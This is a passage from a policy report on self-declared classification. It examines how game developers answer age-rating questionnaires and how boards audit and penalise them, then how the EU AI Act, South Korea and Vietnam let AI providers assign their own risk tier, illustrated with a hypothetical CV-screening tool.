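The gain from underreporting also varies with the content. The developer of a chess game has nothing to hide, and the developer of a horror game may even want a high rating. The gain is probably small for most of the questionnaire, which fits the Australian audit's finding that developers rarely left something out. Loot boxes bring in much of a free game's revenue, so the gain from hiding them could be larger. But none of these researchers measured how much a higher rating reduces sales. In Australia the reduction could be fairly small, because an M rating is only a recommendation.

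A developer can also follow its commercial interest without lying. Rereading the rules and redoing the form takes time, and if nothing happens to developers who skip this, a busy one will leave a wrong rating in place. In that case, g is just the time saved, and the developer would have corrected the rating if the penalty had been higher.

### Why silence can pay

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, in theory, companies will reveal even bad news about their products when they can prove or withhold the facts but can't fake them.

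Suppose five games sell similar loot boxes, and the chances of winning the rare prize are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. If no developer publishes its odds, players assume the average, 3%. The developers with odds of 4% and 5% therefore do better by publishing them. Players now know that a silent developer has odds of 1%, 2% or 3%, and they assume 2%. The developer with odds of 3% then has a reason to publish, and after that so does the one with 2%. Only the developer with odds of 1% stays silent, and players can infer its odds from that.

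This works only if customers notice the silence and assume the worst. With age ratings, Xiao argues, a missing notice leads parents to believe that a game has no loot boxes. If he is right, the developers with the most to hide gain the most from silence. He suggested that when the developer of an older game doesn't reply to a rating board's questions, the board should state that it doesn't know whether the game has loot boxes. PEGI objected that this warning would end up on many games without loot boxes, and that parents would learn to ignore it.

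Grossman and Milgrom's argument also assumes that sellers can't lie, but a developer can easily tick the wrong box. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel addressed this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), which studies claims that a speaker can make freely and a listener can't check. Economists now call such claims cheap talk. They can still carry some information if the two sides want similar things. The further their interests diverge, the vaguer the claims become, until they carry no information.

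For example, say the strength of a game's content is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The board wants the rating to match the content, and the developer wants it 0.1 lower. The board can't rely on precise answers, because every developer would understate its content a little. But it can learn something by offering a choice between "mild" and "strong". Suppose developers below 0.7 choose "mild" and the rest choose "strong". The board will rate each group at its average, which is 0.35 for "mild" and 0.85 for "strong". A developer at exactly 0.7 wants a rating of 0.6, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference. Developers below 0.7 prefer "mild", and those above it prefer "strong".

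The board has learned only whether the game is above or below 0.7. "Mild" now covers more than two thirds of the scale, including some fairly strong content. If developers wanted ratings at least 0.25 lower, no dividing line would work, and the board would learn nothing from their answers.

Age-rating questionnaires differ from this model in two ways. The board in the model expects developers to slant their answers and adjusts for it, but IARC's algorithm calculates the rating from the answers as given, so a false answer gets the developer the rating it wanted. But anyone can check the answers later by playing the game, and Xiao needed an hour at most to find the loot boxes in each unlabelled game. The prospect of a check encourages truthful answers only if checks are frequent enough to worry developers.

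### Can the data separate error from intent?

A developer that has made an honest mistake should correct it once it knows about it. In June 2024, Xiao and Lund reported the games that had failed to disclose loot boxes or their odds, and months later all of them still fell short. But the researchers sent their list to Apple, Ukie and the government, so the developers may never have heard about it. The result is much better evidence of weak enforcement than of intent, especially since Ukie had promised severe fines and removal from the app stores, as the Royal Society (2025) points out.

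Advertising gives a better test, because some of the companies certainly knew the rule. British rules require game adverts to disclose loot boxes. *Still failing to disclose loot box presence* (Xiao, Deery and colleagues, 2025) found in preliminary results that only 65 of 618 adverts did so, and 64 of those came from companies that the advertising regulator or the press had already criticised. In South Korea, where companies face fines and even imprisonment for the same omission, 56.6% of 106 adverts complied. Pressure clearly helps, but companies can also learn about the rule from public criticism. Those that improved may not have known the rule before, or they may have ignored it until someone noticed.

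Another test is whether a company gives different answers in different places. *Genshin Impact*, one of the world's most profitable games, lacked the ESRB's loot box notice for more than two years. Xiao blames both the developer, which had not submitted the relevant information, and the ESRB, which failed to spot the omission. But the game had the notice from PEGI and on Google Play, where the notice depends on the developer's own answers. A company trying to hide its loot boxes would be unlikely to declare them there, so the omission looks like carelessness, even though the company had a strong commercial reason to hide them.

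*Toy Blast* looks worse because Apple's store rated it 4+, but Xiao and Lund found that players had to certify that they were over 18 before they could play. A player who gave too low an age could immediately enter another. Carter's team found similar conflicts in 30 of 31 top-earning games. *Gardenscapes*, for example, was rated G on Google Play and 4+ on Apple's store, but its privacy policy gave an age of 16. Carter called this "misleading and deceptive conduct designed to induce sales", according to the University of Sydney. That goes further than the evidence, because the age in a privacy policy often reflects data protection law rather than the game's content. Even for *Toy Blast*, the company's lawyers may have chosen one age while someone else filled in Apple's form.

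The evidence shows that disclosure is poor where honesty may cost money and enforcement is weak. It doesn't show how many developers knowingly gave false answers, how many misunderstood the rules and how many never checked them. A board could narrow this down with an experiment, sending a plain explanation of the rule, with no threat attached, to a random half of the developers with missing declarations. If that half made more corrections than the other, this would suggest ignorance or forgetfulness. If most developers ignored the letter but corrected their answers after a second one that threatened removal, it would be much harder to call the original errors honest.

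## How do ratings boards check what developers declare?

Ratings boards examine boxed games before they go on sale. Most digital games get an automatic rating instead, and the boards check a few of them afterwards. Australian officials check about one game for every 85 automatic ratings, so a typical false answer has roughly a 1% chance of being checked. How well these checks work therefore depends heavily on which games officials choose and what happens to developers they catch.

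Automatic ratings far outnumber human ones. In 2025, Germany's USK reviewed 1,675 games by its standard procedure, which a game must pass before it can be sold as a physical product, according to GamesMarket's *USK Annual Statistics*. That year, 1.3 million digital games and apps got a USK rating automatically through IARC, about 776 for every game that a USK panel discussed.

### Reviewing a game before it goes on sale

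The publisher of a boxed game sends the ESRB a completed questionnaire and a video. The video must show typical play, the most extreme content, and any relevant content that players can't normally reach. At least three trained raters watch it and recommend a rating, according to ESRB's *Ratings Process*. The ESRB sometimes compares their recommendation with its ratings of similar games before confirming it. The publisher can accept the result, or change the game and start again.

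ESRB's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives two reasons why raters don't play a game before rating it. Many games last more than 50 hours, so three raters would need over 150 hours in total to finish one, and what they saw would still depend on how they played. It adds that some raters play games after release to check whether the publisher left anything out. The ESRB keeps raters' names secret and bars them from having ties to the industry, so that publishers can't put pressure on them.

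Under this procedure, the raters judge the content, but the publisher chooses what to show them. If a publisher considers a decapitation scene mild, the raters will disagree, as long as the scene is in the video. They are unlikely to notice a scene that the publisher forgot or chose to leave out.

At PEGI, the publisher's answers produce a provisional rating. An examiner from NICAM in the Netherlands or the Games Rating Authority in the UK then watches footage of the game and plays it, trying out weapons and different ways for characters to interact. The publisher gets its licence after 4 to 10 working days, according to AskAboutGames' *PEGI Ratings Offer Parents Much More Than Age Limits*. The examiners know PEGI's criteria better than most developers do, so they should catch many of the misunderstandings that make self-declared ratings inaccurate.

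Ratings boards' checks don't catch everything. *Stardew Valley*, a farming game, has a casino with blackjack and slot machines in one part of it. PEGI says its original assessment, which rated the game 7, left out the casino because the publisher had not declared it. A later review found the casino, and PEGI raised the rating to 12 in 2020. This suggests that examiners rely on the publisher's form to know where to look, at least in a long game.

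Apple's staff also review apps, including updates, before release. That may be one reason fewer top-earning games broke the Australian loot box and gambling rules on Apple's store than on Google Play.

In July 2025 Apple replaced its 12+ and 17+ ratings with 13+, 16+ and 18+. It also added questions, including some about violent themes and medical topics, which developers had to answer by the end of January 2026 to keep submitting updates without interruption. Xiao had wanted IARC to do much the same for loot boxes. A deadline like this reaches developers who have forgotten about their rating or never heard of the new rule, but it doesn't help much with developers willing to give a false answer.

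### Rating first and checking later

IARC's algorithm issues the rating, and the boards look for mistakes after the game goes on sale. The boards share a monitoring programme that concentrates on risky content, such as first-person shooters, blood and gore, and simulated gambling, according to the Classification Board's annual report (2025). A complaint or a news story can also lead to a check.

In Australia, the Board trains staff from the government department that supports it, and they do nearly all of this work. If they disagree with a rating, they can revoke it and replace it with their own. They can also do this when the age category is right but the consumer advice is misleading, incorrect or grossly inadequate.

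IARC issued 394,619 Australian ratings in the year to June 2025. The staff checked 4,537 games and the Board checked another 84, equal to about 1.2% of the ratings issued.

They revoked 3,841 ratings, or 83% of those they checked. In 1,892 cases (49% of the revocations) the new rating was higher, and in 300 cases (8%) it was lower. The other 1,649 revocations (43%) changed only the consumer advice.

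### What follows from the 83%

Most of these were targeted checks, so the 83% is not an error rate for IARC ratings in general.

Suppose a store has 100,000 games, and officials check 1,000 gambling and shooting games and find that 830 have wrong ratings, an error rate of 83%. The error rate for the whole store would be 0.83% if all the other games have correct ratings, but about 31% if 30% of them have wrong ratings.

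The real figures set equally loose limits on the error rate. Officials found 2,192 games rated too low or too high and 2,429 rated correctly. The error rate for the year could therefore be anywhere from about 0.6%, if every unchecked rating was right, to 99.4%, if every one was wrong. These limits are approximate because some of the games may have received their ratings in an earlier year.

The Board says targeted checks change more ratings than random ones, so it presumably has results from random checks. Publishing those separately would be far more useful than publishing the 83%.

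Officials found the wrong category in 47% of the games they checked when looking for likely errors, compared with 19% in the random audits of 2015–16. Targeting checks this way is a sensible use of a small staff, although the criteria changed between the two periods.

The rest of the 83% has less to do with targeting. In the old random audits, officials changed either the category or the advice for about three quarters of the games, so a high figure is normal when changes to the advice count. Similarly, the Board revoked 66 of the 84 ratings it checked itself (79%), even though suspicion probably wasn't the reason for those checks. Nearly all of them involved a certificate for selling a physical copy. The annual report does not show how many of the advice changes were serious and how many only made the wording more exact.

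Officials raised ratings about six times as often as they lowered them, whereas the random audits had mostly found developers being too strict. But officials were looking for violence and gambling that children might see, and weren't asked to look for games rated too strictly, such as puzzle games rated M. The difference therefore doesn't show that developers have become less honest.

Australia's new minimum ratings for loot boxes and simulated gambling had also taken effect, and the number of R 18+ ratings from IARC rose from 1,944 to 7,501 in a year. The new minimums probably also led to many upward corrections. They may explain why the share of checks that ended in revocation rose from 73% to 83%, though officials may instead have become better at choosing what to check.

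A checking programme of this size can correct only a small share of the wrong ratings. If the old error rate of 19% still applied, about 75,000 of the year's ratings were in the wrong category. Officials corrected 2,192, about 3% of that number. They may have caught a much larger share of the worst cases, but the published figures can't show whether they did.

### Do trained classifiers and streaming services do better?

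Australia also lets accredited classifiers rate films and games. They must complete a training course and pass an exam, and companies can then use their ratings without asking the Board. Much of their work in 2024–25 was for the launch of the streaming service HBO Max. Netflix and Amazon rate their own films and series with government-approved software, and a company called Spherex does the same for its clients.

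The Board gives these ratings a general check, then thoroughly checks those that seem wrong, have drawn complaints or involve sensitive content. The table compares the thorough checks with the checks of IARC ratings.

| Who or what produced the rating | Ratings in 2024–25 | Checked | Revoked | Wrong category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IARC | 394,619 | 4,621 (1.2%) | 3,841 (83%) | 2,192 (47%) |
| Accredited classifiers | 2,958 | 79 (2.7%) | 49 (62%) | 27 (34%) |
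| Netflix | 2,237 | 46 (2.1%) | 32 (70%) | 10 (22%) |
| Spherex | 1,110 | 19 (1.7%) | 11 (58%) | 4 (21%) |
| Amazon | 3,907 | 22 (0.6%) | 7 (32%) | 5 (23%) |

*Percentages in the last two columns are shares of the ratings checked.*

The Board revoked 32% of the ratings it checked from Amazon's software and 70% of those from Netflix's, but almost all of that difference is in the consumer advice. It found the wrong category in just over a fifth of its checks for each of the three streaming tools. The samples are also so small that one more mistake would have moved Amazon's rate by nearly five percentage points.

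Among the ratings the Board examined, trained classifiers got the category wrong 34% of the time, more often than the software did. This comparison is also unreliable, because the Board chose which ratings to examine and may have had stronger reasons to doubt some groups than others.

The general check, which covered all 2,958 of the classifiers' ratings, gives a more useful measure of how often they were wrong. The Board changed the category of 27, or 0.9%. Trained people rarely get the category wrong if the check was good at spotting problems, but the true error rate could be much higher if it was superficial.

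The classifiers also have an easier job than a game developer filling in a questionnaire. They cannot rate material that is likely to be banned in Australia, and companies sometimes take a case to the Board when a classifier is unsure which of two ratings applies. Training and being able to refer hard cases to the Board should both reduce honest errors, but the company that wants the rating still has a commercial interest in the result.

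Before the Board revokes a classifier's rating, the Board's director must explain the grounds in writing and give the classifier seven days to reply. The reply gives the Board a chance to learn why the classifier chose that rating.

Checking costs money, and self-classification reduces the fees that companies pay. The Australian scheme's income from applications fell by 42% in 2024–25, to about A$1.3 million, mainly because companies had started rating more of their own material. The owners of approved tools reimburse the Board for its checks, but nobody reimburses it for checking accredited classifiers. In a submission on fees, the Classification Board (2025) suggested charging companies based on the number of ratings it has to oversee.

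The Classification Board (2026) has since opposed a proposal to make self-classification the default in Australia. It wants companies to choose between the Board, an accredited classifier and an approved tool. The Board has an interest in keeping its own role, but it accepts wider use of automated tools, provided the monitoring is good enough.

### Hidden content on the disc

The best-known failure of a ratings check involved a boxed game that human raters had assessed before release. In September 2004 the publisher Take-Two and its studio Rockstar submitted *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* to the ESRB. They did not mention image files that could make female characters appear nude, or a sex mini-game that was still in the code but that players couldn't reach. The ESRB rated the game M, for players aged 17 and over.

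The companies had not clearly broken any rule. The ESRB's published rules did not then require publishers to disclose content that players could reach only by modifying the game, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2006).

The PlayStation 2 version went on sale in October 2004 with the hidden material on the disc. The PC version followed on 7 June 2005, and two days later players posted a program called "Hot Coffee" that unlocked the mini-game. Neither three raters watching the publisher's video nor an examiner playing the game normally could have found it, because reaching it required altering the software.

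On 20 July the ESRB (2005) revoked the game's M rating and had Rockstar tell shops to stop selling it. Shops could put Adults Only stickers on their copies or exchange them for a version without the hidden scene. Most shops refused to sell the Adults Only version. The Federal Trade Commission reported that, according to Take-Two, the returned games cost the company $24.5 million. The ESRB also began requiring publishers to disclose relevant hidden content or remove it from the disc.

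The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, then accused the companies of deceiving customers by advertising the M rating without mentioning the unrated material. The companies settled without paying a fine, but agreed to set up a system for reviewing all the content in a game before submitting it for a rating. Breaking the agreement could cost them up to $11,000 per violation. The case shows that a misleading rating can be a legal problem in the US even when the publisher has followed the ratings board's rules.

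### What happens to developers who get caught?

In 2006, the year after the *San Andreas* affair, the ESRB raised its maximum fine for failing to disclose content to $1 million. It could also make a publisher withdraw adverts or put corrected stickers on boxes, or suspend the publisher from the rating system, according to Engadget's *ESRB* (2006). Suspension may frighten publishers most, because they would have trouble selling new games without the ESRB rating that console makers and some large shops require.

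The fines apply only to physical games. For games rated through IARC, the ESRB relies on changing the rating shown in the store, which it calls "an effective enforcement mechanism". Changing the rating protects parents who check the page later, but it does little to deter developers.

PEGI can fine a publisher up to €500,000 per violation, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. In 2023 it fined two publishers €5,000 each, 1% of that maximum, for not disclosing paid random items when they submitted their games. The games were Activision Blizzard's *Diablo Immortal* and Plaion's special edition of *Hunt: Showdown*.

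Both companies corrected their store listings immediately. That may have kept the fines low, because the amount depends partly on whether the company has fixed the problem. This leniency encourages publishers to cooperate once PEGI has caught them, but it gives them little reason to declare a loot box in the first place.

Those are the only two fines among the 39 cases that PEGI lists for 2004 to 2023. Most of the other cases are disputes about what the rating should have been. PEGI lowered the rating in 15 cases and raised it in only five. Both parents and publishers can complain, but a publisher has a good reason to challenge a strict rating and none to report a lenient one. A board that relied on complaints would therefore hear mostly about over-rating.

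PEGI has since taken on more checking of its own. When it updated its code of conduct, it planned to start monitoring in April 2024 whether publishers displayed the labels for in-game purchases and random items, according to Video Games Europe's *PEGI*. It is still reluctant to punish, and in slides from June 2026 it says its enforcement plan is to make the process more visible, "with sanctions at the very end".

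Stores have a stronger sanction than the boards, because they can remove a game altogether. But they also compete for developers. At a meeting that month, PEGI acknowledged that some of its partners were losing developers to Steam because it had fewer rules, according to notes from Better Internet for Kids. Strict enforcement could push more developers towards stores that don't use PEGI ratings.

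### When the game or the rules change

Even a careful review before release cannot cover the new content that many games now receive for years afterward. The ESRB normally lets downloadable content share the original game's rating, but the publisher has to submit anything stronger. The publisher must therefore judge whether the new material is stronger, which brings some self-classification back into a process that human raters had controlled. If the ESRB discovers that a compulsory update no longer fits the rating, it changes the rating of the whole game.

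PEGI had to deal with change on a larger scale in 2026, when it began rating how games make money, keep players coming back and let them communicate. Its earlier criteria were mainly about content. These are some of the new minimum ratings:

| Feature | Minimum PEGI rating |
|---|---|
| Rewards for returning regularly, such as daily quests | 7 |
| Time-limited or quantity-limited offers | 12 |
| Loss of content or status that a player already has, as a penalty for staying away | 12 |
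| Paid random items | 16 |
| Purchases linked to cryptocurrency | 18 |
| Online communication with no way to mute, block or report others | 18 |

PEGI chose an age rating of 16 for paid random items partly as a matter of policy. Academics had pointed out that there was no hard evidence of harm, but PEGI went ahead because it wanted to inform parents.

Some of these features are harder to check than violence. An examiner can see blood in the first minute of a fight. But to find out whether a game takes away a player's possessions after a week's absence, the examiner has to stay away for a week, study the game's rules or trust the developer.

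In Britain, a developer that answers honestly under the communication rule may also be admitting to a breach of the law. A game with chat but no blocking or reporting tools could break the UK's Online Safety Act as well as getting a PEGI 18, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The Act allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue. The sensible response is to build the tools, but some developers could be tempted to claim tools that barely work.

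PEGI hopes that lower ratings will reward safer design, though Germany's experience is discouraging. The USK introduced similar rules about two years earlier and offered a lower rating to games that had spending switched off by default. Companies used this option for only one game in two years. Most apparently valued a lower age rating less than the sales they would have lost.

When PEGI began re-rating existing games in October, it concentrated on online games that keep receiving updates. It saw little point in changing the rating of a game on a disc that a sequel would soon replace, and gave the annual football game *FIFA 23* as an example.

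PEGI could not apply all the new criteria to old games. It said in June that it had no database showing which games put pressure on players to return, because it had never asked developers about that. It had much clearer information about loot boxes, so it planned to move every game with them, old or new, to a 16 rating.

If PEGI finds the games through their developers' past declarations, it will raise the ratings of only those games whose developers told the truth. It would need complaints, outside researchers or its own examiners to find the undeclared ones, and most of the games in Xiao's Google Play sample had no notice.

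## Where does AI law let developers choose their own risk tier?

The EU AI Act lets a provider decide whether its AI system is high-risk, and nobody has to approve the decision before the system goes on sale. A provider that claims the Article 6(3) exemption for a use the Act lists as high-risk must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can overrule the provider later. None of this applies yet. The EU postponed the rules in July 2026, and those for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027.

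South Korea and Vietnam also leave the first decision to the company, but they differ from the EU in who hears about it.

### How a system becomes high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or its intended use. The product rule covers AI in goods, such as many medical devices, that already need a safety check by an outside body under other EU laws. Providers can't use the Article 6(3) exemption for these systems.

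The provider's intentions also matter less under the product rule. An AI component is a safety component if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger. It is also one if its failure would endanger people's health and safety, whatever the provider intended. A lift manufacturer can't avoid this classification by describing the sensor that stops the doors closing on people as a convenience feature.

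The rule about uses relies on a list called Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The rule applies only to particular uses within each area. In employment, these include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example.

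Whether a system has a listed use depends on its "intended purpose". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines this as the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider writes all of these, so it has a lot of control over the facts that decide the system's tier.

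The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to limit providers' control over their own risk tier. If a provider markets a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. For example, banning hiring decisions in the terms of service wouldn't rule out that use if the adverts show recruiters using the product.

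A provider that concludes its system has no listed use doesn't have to write an assessment or register anything, because those duties apply only to providers that acknowledge a listed use and then claim the exemption. A company that wrongly decides its product isn't a hiring tool therefore leaves less of a record than one that acknowledges it is and claims an exemption.

### The four conditions for an exemption

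A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk tier if it meets any one of four conditions. The examples below come from the European Commission's draft.

| Condition | Would qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" to the person deciding |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
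| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing officials' completed benefit checks, for quality control | Proposing the outcome of a live case |
| Preparatory task | Showing an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending what to decide in a particular case |

The conditions all describe systems that have little influence on a decision about a person. The Commission reads them as a complete list, so a provider can't claim an exemption just by arguing that its system is safe. A provider whose system meets a condition also doesn't have to show separately that the system carries no serious risk. But the draft says that providers should interpret the conditions narrowly, and that the system must not materially influence the outcome.

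A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets any of the conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Merely grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it may involve no judgement or prediction about them.

### A CV-screening tool, step by step

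Suppose a company sells a program called *Siftwell*. It compares each CV with the job advert and gives the applicant a match score from 0 to 100. The recruiter sees every applicant, highest scores first, and can open any CV. The company calls this a "preparatory task" because a human makes every hiring decision.

*Siftwell* clearly has a listed use, since it analyses applications and evaluates candidates. The human recruiter makes no difference at this stage. The European Commission points out that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, and that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway.

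The company then has to show that the task is preparatory. Under the draft, a preparatory task comes before the assessment and gives the decision-maker only general input, so a program that evaluates the individual case does not qualify. One of the draft's examples is a tool almost identical to *Siftwell*. It scores and ranks candidates for recruiters, who remain free to override it. The Commission classes it as high-risk because recruiters would use the scores as a main basis for their decisions.

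If 300 people apply and the recruiter has time to read 20 CVs, the applicant the software ranks 150th has no real chance, even though the software never rejected anyone.

The profiling rule would defeat the company's argument even if the task were preparatory. *Siftwell* automatically processes personal data to judge how well each person would suit a job, so the company can't use the exemption and has to treat the product as high-risk.

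The company could instead remove the score. A simpler version, *Siftwell Basic*, copies each applicant's degrees, job titles and dates into a database that recruiters can search. The Commission's draft says a tool like this is exempt. It isn't entirely clear which condition applies, because the draft calls the work a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks.

The search box poses a harder problem because its results can look a lot like a shortlist. A recruiter who types in "Python" and "five years' experience" might get back 12 of the 300 applicants. One of the draft's high-risk examples is a tool that searches the web and an agency's own CV databases for people who meet a recruiter's criteria, then produces a shortlist. Someone could distinguish the two, perhaps by arguing that the search box organises information while the other tool selects people. But a provider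 could read both examples carefully and still choose the wrong tier in good faith.

Selling the scoring feature as a separate module wouldn't lower the original *Siftwell*'s risk tier. If the parts work together to influence a decision about a person, the Commission would assess them as one system.

### The written assessment

If the company ignored all this and claimed the exemption for the full *Siftwell*, including the score, Article 6(4) would require it to document its assessment before putting the product on the market. The European Commission expects the document to describe the intended purpose, explain why the use is on the high-risk list, identify the exemption condition that applies, and explain why the system does not profile people.

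The last item would be difficult to write honestly, because the company would have to explain why a score for how well a person suits a job is not an evaluation of that person. Writing the explanation could make a careless provider notice its mistake. If the provider is dishonest, an authority could later use the document against it.

No one routinely reads the assessment, though. The company keeps it on file and hands it over if an authority asks.

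### What happened to the public register

The company must also register *Siftwell* in the EU database under Article 49(2). In November 2025, the Commission proposed abolishing this duty for exempted systems as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to make the Act easier to follow. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected that the change would weaken accountability and encourage providers to claim the exemption wrongly.

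The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, kept the duty to register. The final law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its official text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not change that duty, the four conditions, the profiling rule, the written assessment or the procedure for reclassifying a system.

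It does remove two items from the registration form: a short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk, and a list of the EU countries where the system is available. The provider still has to give its contact details, the system's name and intended purpose, the condition it relies on, and whether the system is still on the market.

The regulation's opening explanatory notes, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, describe registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" and say that the shorter form reduces costs without undermining protection. The saving must be small, because the provider still has to write out its full reasoning for its own files. The public loses more, because an employer or journalist who looks up *Siftwell* will see the company's claim to perform a preparatory task but not the reasoning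 behind it.

Even a short entry is far better than none, because a researcher could compare the claimed condition with the company's adverts. For example, "preparatory task" would seem inconsistent with a website that promises to find the best five candidates in seconds. Authorities could also draw a random sample of exempted systems from the register, which they couldn't do without a list. Under the Act, they may make such checks and must take the database into account.

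The public can't see entries for law enforcement, migration and border control systems, which go into a restricted part of the database, although mistakes in these areas can deprive people of their liberty.

### Who can overrule the provider?

National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules in each EU country, supervise most of these systems. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model, with some exceptions, and systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

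Under Article 80, an authority that has good reason to doubt an exemption evaluates the system against the four conditions and the Commission's guidelines. If it finds *Siftwell* is high-risk, it orders the company to meet the high-risk requirements by a deadline. The company must correct the product everywhere in the EU, not just in the country that investigated it. If the company doesn't, the authority can restrict the product or take it off the market.

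The company faces a fine under Article 80 if it misses the deadline, or if it misclassified the system to avoid the requirements. A company that made an honest mistake and corrects it in time faces neither fine. That is fair to confused providers, but it means an authority has to prove intent, which is hard from a wrong classification alone. Internal emails or contradictory sales material would help. So would clear guidelines, because a company whose product matches a published high-risk example can't easily claim to have misunderstood.

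For breaches of a provider's duties, the Act sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. The Digital Omnibus extended this concession to small mid-caps, which are companies just too large to count as small or medium-sized.

The loot box calculation also applies here. Suppose the high-risk requirements would cost the company €200,000. If an authority catches the company misclassifying its system, the company must pay the maximum fine and still spend the €200,000 to comply. If g is the cost avoided, F the fine and L the later cost of complying, misclassification saves money on average unless the chance of detection exceeds g ÷ (F + L).

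| Provider's annual turnover | Maximum fine | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| €20 million (small or medium-sized) | €600,000 | 25% |
| €100 million (small mid-cap), before the Omnibus | €15 million | 1.3% |
| €100 million (small mid-cap), after the Omnibus | €3 million | 6.3% |
| €2 billion | €60 million | 0.3% |

The fines look strong enough to deter a large company even if authorities rarely check, but they deter a small company much less. Authorities also seldom impose the maximum. For example, PEGI's two fines in 2023 were 1% of the maximum it could impose. At that rate, the small company's fine would be €6,000, and misclassifying would be profitable unless detection were almost certain. This calculation leaves out lost customers and legal fees, which could easily matter more than the fine.

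The penalty for not registering is less clear. The Act's list of breaches that carry the €15 million maximum doesn't specifically mention failing to register an exempted system, so the amount may depend on national penalty rules. The Omnibus closed this gap for systems under the AI Office. Under the Future of Life Institute's text, the Office can apply the €15 million or 3% ceiling to a breach of any applicable provision, including those not on the list.

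### Providers also check their own high-risk systems

If the company accepts that *Siftwell* is high-risk, it has to manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep records, design the product for human oversight, and test its accuracy. Under Article 43, the company itself must check that *Siftwell* meets these requirements before selling it.

Deciding whether a product meets its tier's requirements is separate from choosing the tier. A company could classify its product correctly and then wrongly conclude that it meets the requirements, or choose the wrong tier and never check the product against the right ones. A game publisher that honestly declares violence in a boxed game still has to satisfy ESRB raters or a PEGI examiner, but an honest provider of a hiring tool faces no such outside review before launch.

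Biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that may need an outside assessor. Their providers can check their own systems only if they follow official technical standards that cover all the requirements. The Omnibus added an official list of specialities for assessors, which covers AI in regulated products and three kinds of biometric system but has no entry for hiring, education, credit or policing.

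European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines for those standards in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on how providers should manage quality, and were still working on the rest. Until they finish, a company that checks its own hiring tool has to work out for itself what requirements such as "appropriate" accuracy mean.

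The Article 43 rule also weakens one argument for self-classification, that providers need the exemption to avoid a long wait for an outside inspector. Nearly all Annex III systems can skip outside inspection anyway. The exemption instead spares providers the cost of doing the compliance work and the risk of having to defend it.

### When the rules start

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers blamed the delays on late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

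The high-risk rules also exempt any system put on the market before the new date, unless the company later makes significant changes to its design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A company could therefore launch *Siftwell* in November 2027, sell it to private employers for years without redesigning it, and never have to meet the high-risk requirements.

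IARC's cut-off for the loot box notice had a similar effect on older games. Successful software usually changes a lot, so many older systems will probably come under the rules eventually. But the company makes the first judgement about whether a change is significant, which is another self-classification.

The European Commission's guidelines are also late. The Act required them by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish even a draft until 19 May. Consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy (2026). No final version seems to have appeared by early December, so details such as the treatment of searchable CV databases could still change.

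Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, still expects authorities to use the guidelines as a starting point. That seems right, since Article 80 requires authorities to take them into account when reassessing an exemption.

### Other ways to divide the decision

The EU considered a stricter procedure. Under the European Parliament's June 2023 position, a provider that thought its listed system posed no significant risk would have had to send its reasons to the national authority, which would have had three months to object. The provider would still have made the first judgement, but the authority would have seen its reasoning and learned early which conditions providers misunderstood.

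South Korea makes outside confirmation optional. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires companies to review in advance whether their system is "high-impact", a category that includes AI for hiring and loan decisions. A company that is unsure can ask the science ministry for confirmation. This should help with honest mistakes. *Siftwell Basic*'s developer could ask the ministry about its search box instead of guessing from two conflicting examples.

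It does much less about dishonest companies, which have no reason to ask, and overconfident ones won't ask either. The maximum administrative fine is only 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Under Vietnam's AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, the provider classifies its system as high, medium or low risk before anyone uses it, and can ask the science ministry for guidance if it can't decide. For a high- or medium-risk system, the provider must prepare a file explaining the classification and notify the ministry.

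The ministry therefore hears from companies that put themselves in the stricter tiers but not from those that choose the lowest. It also inspects high-risk systems periodically, but looks at low-risk ones mainly after an incident or a complaint. This makes sense if the classifications are right. But as with Australia's G-rated games, any misclassified system in the lowest tier has been rated too low, and the most serious under-classifications are in this tier, which officials examine least.

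The EU's register does better on this point because it includes systems whose providers have claimed an exemption from the high-risk tier. But, as in Vietnam, a system is left out if its provider denies that it has a listed high-risk use at all.

### The case for letting providers decide

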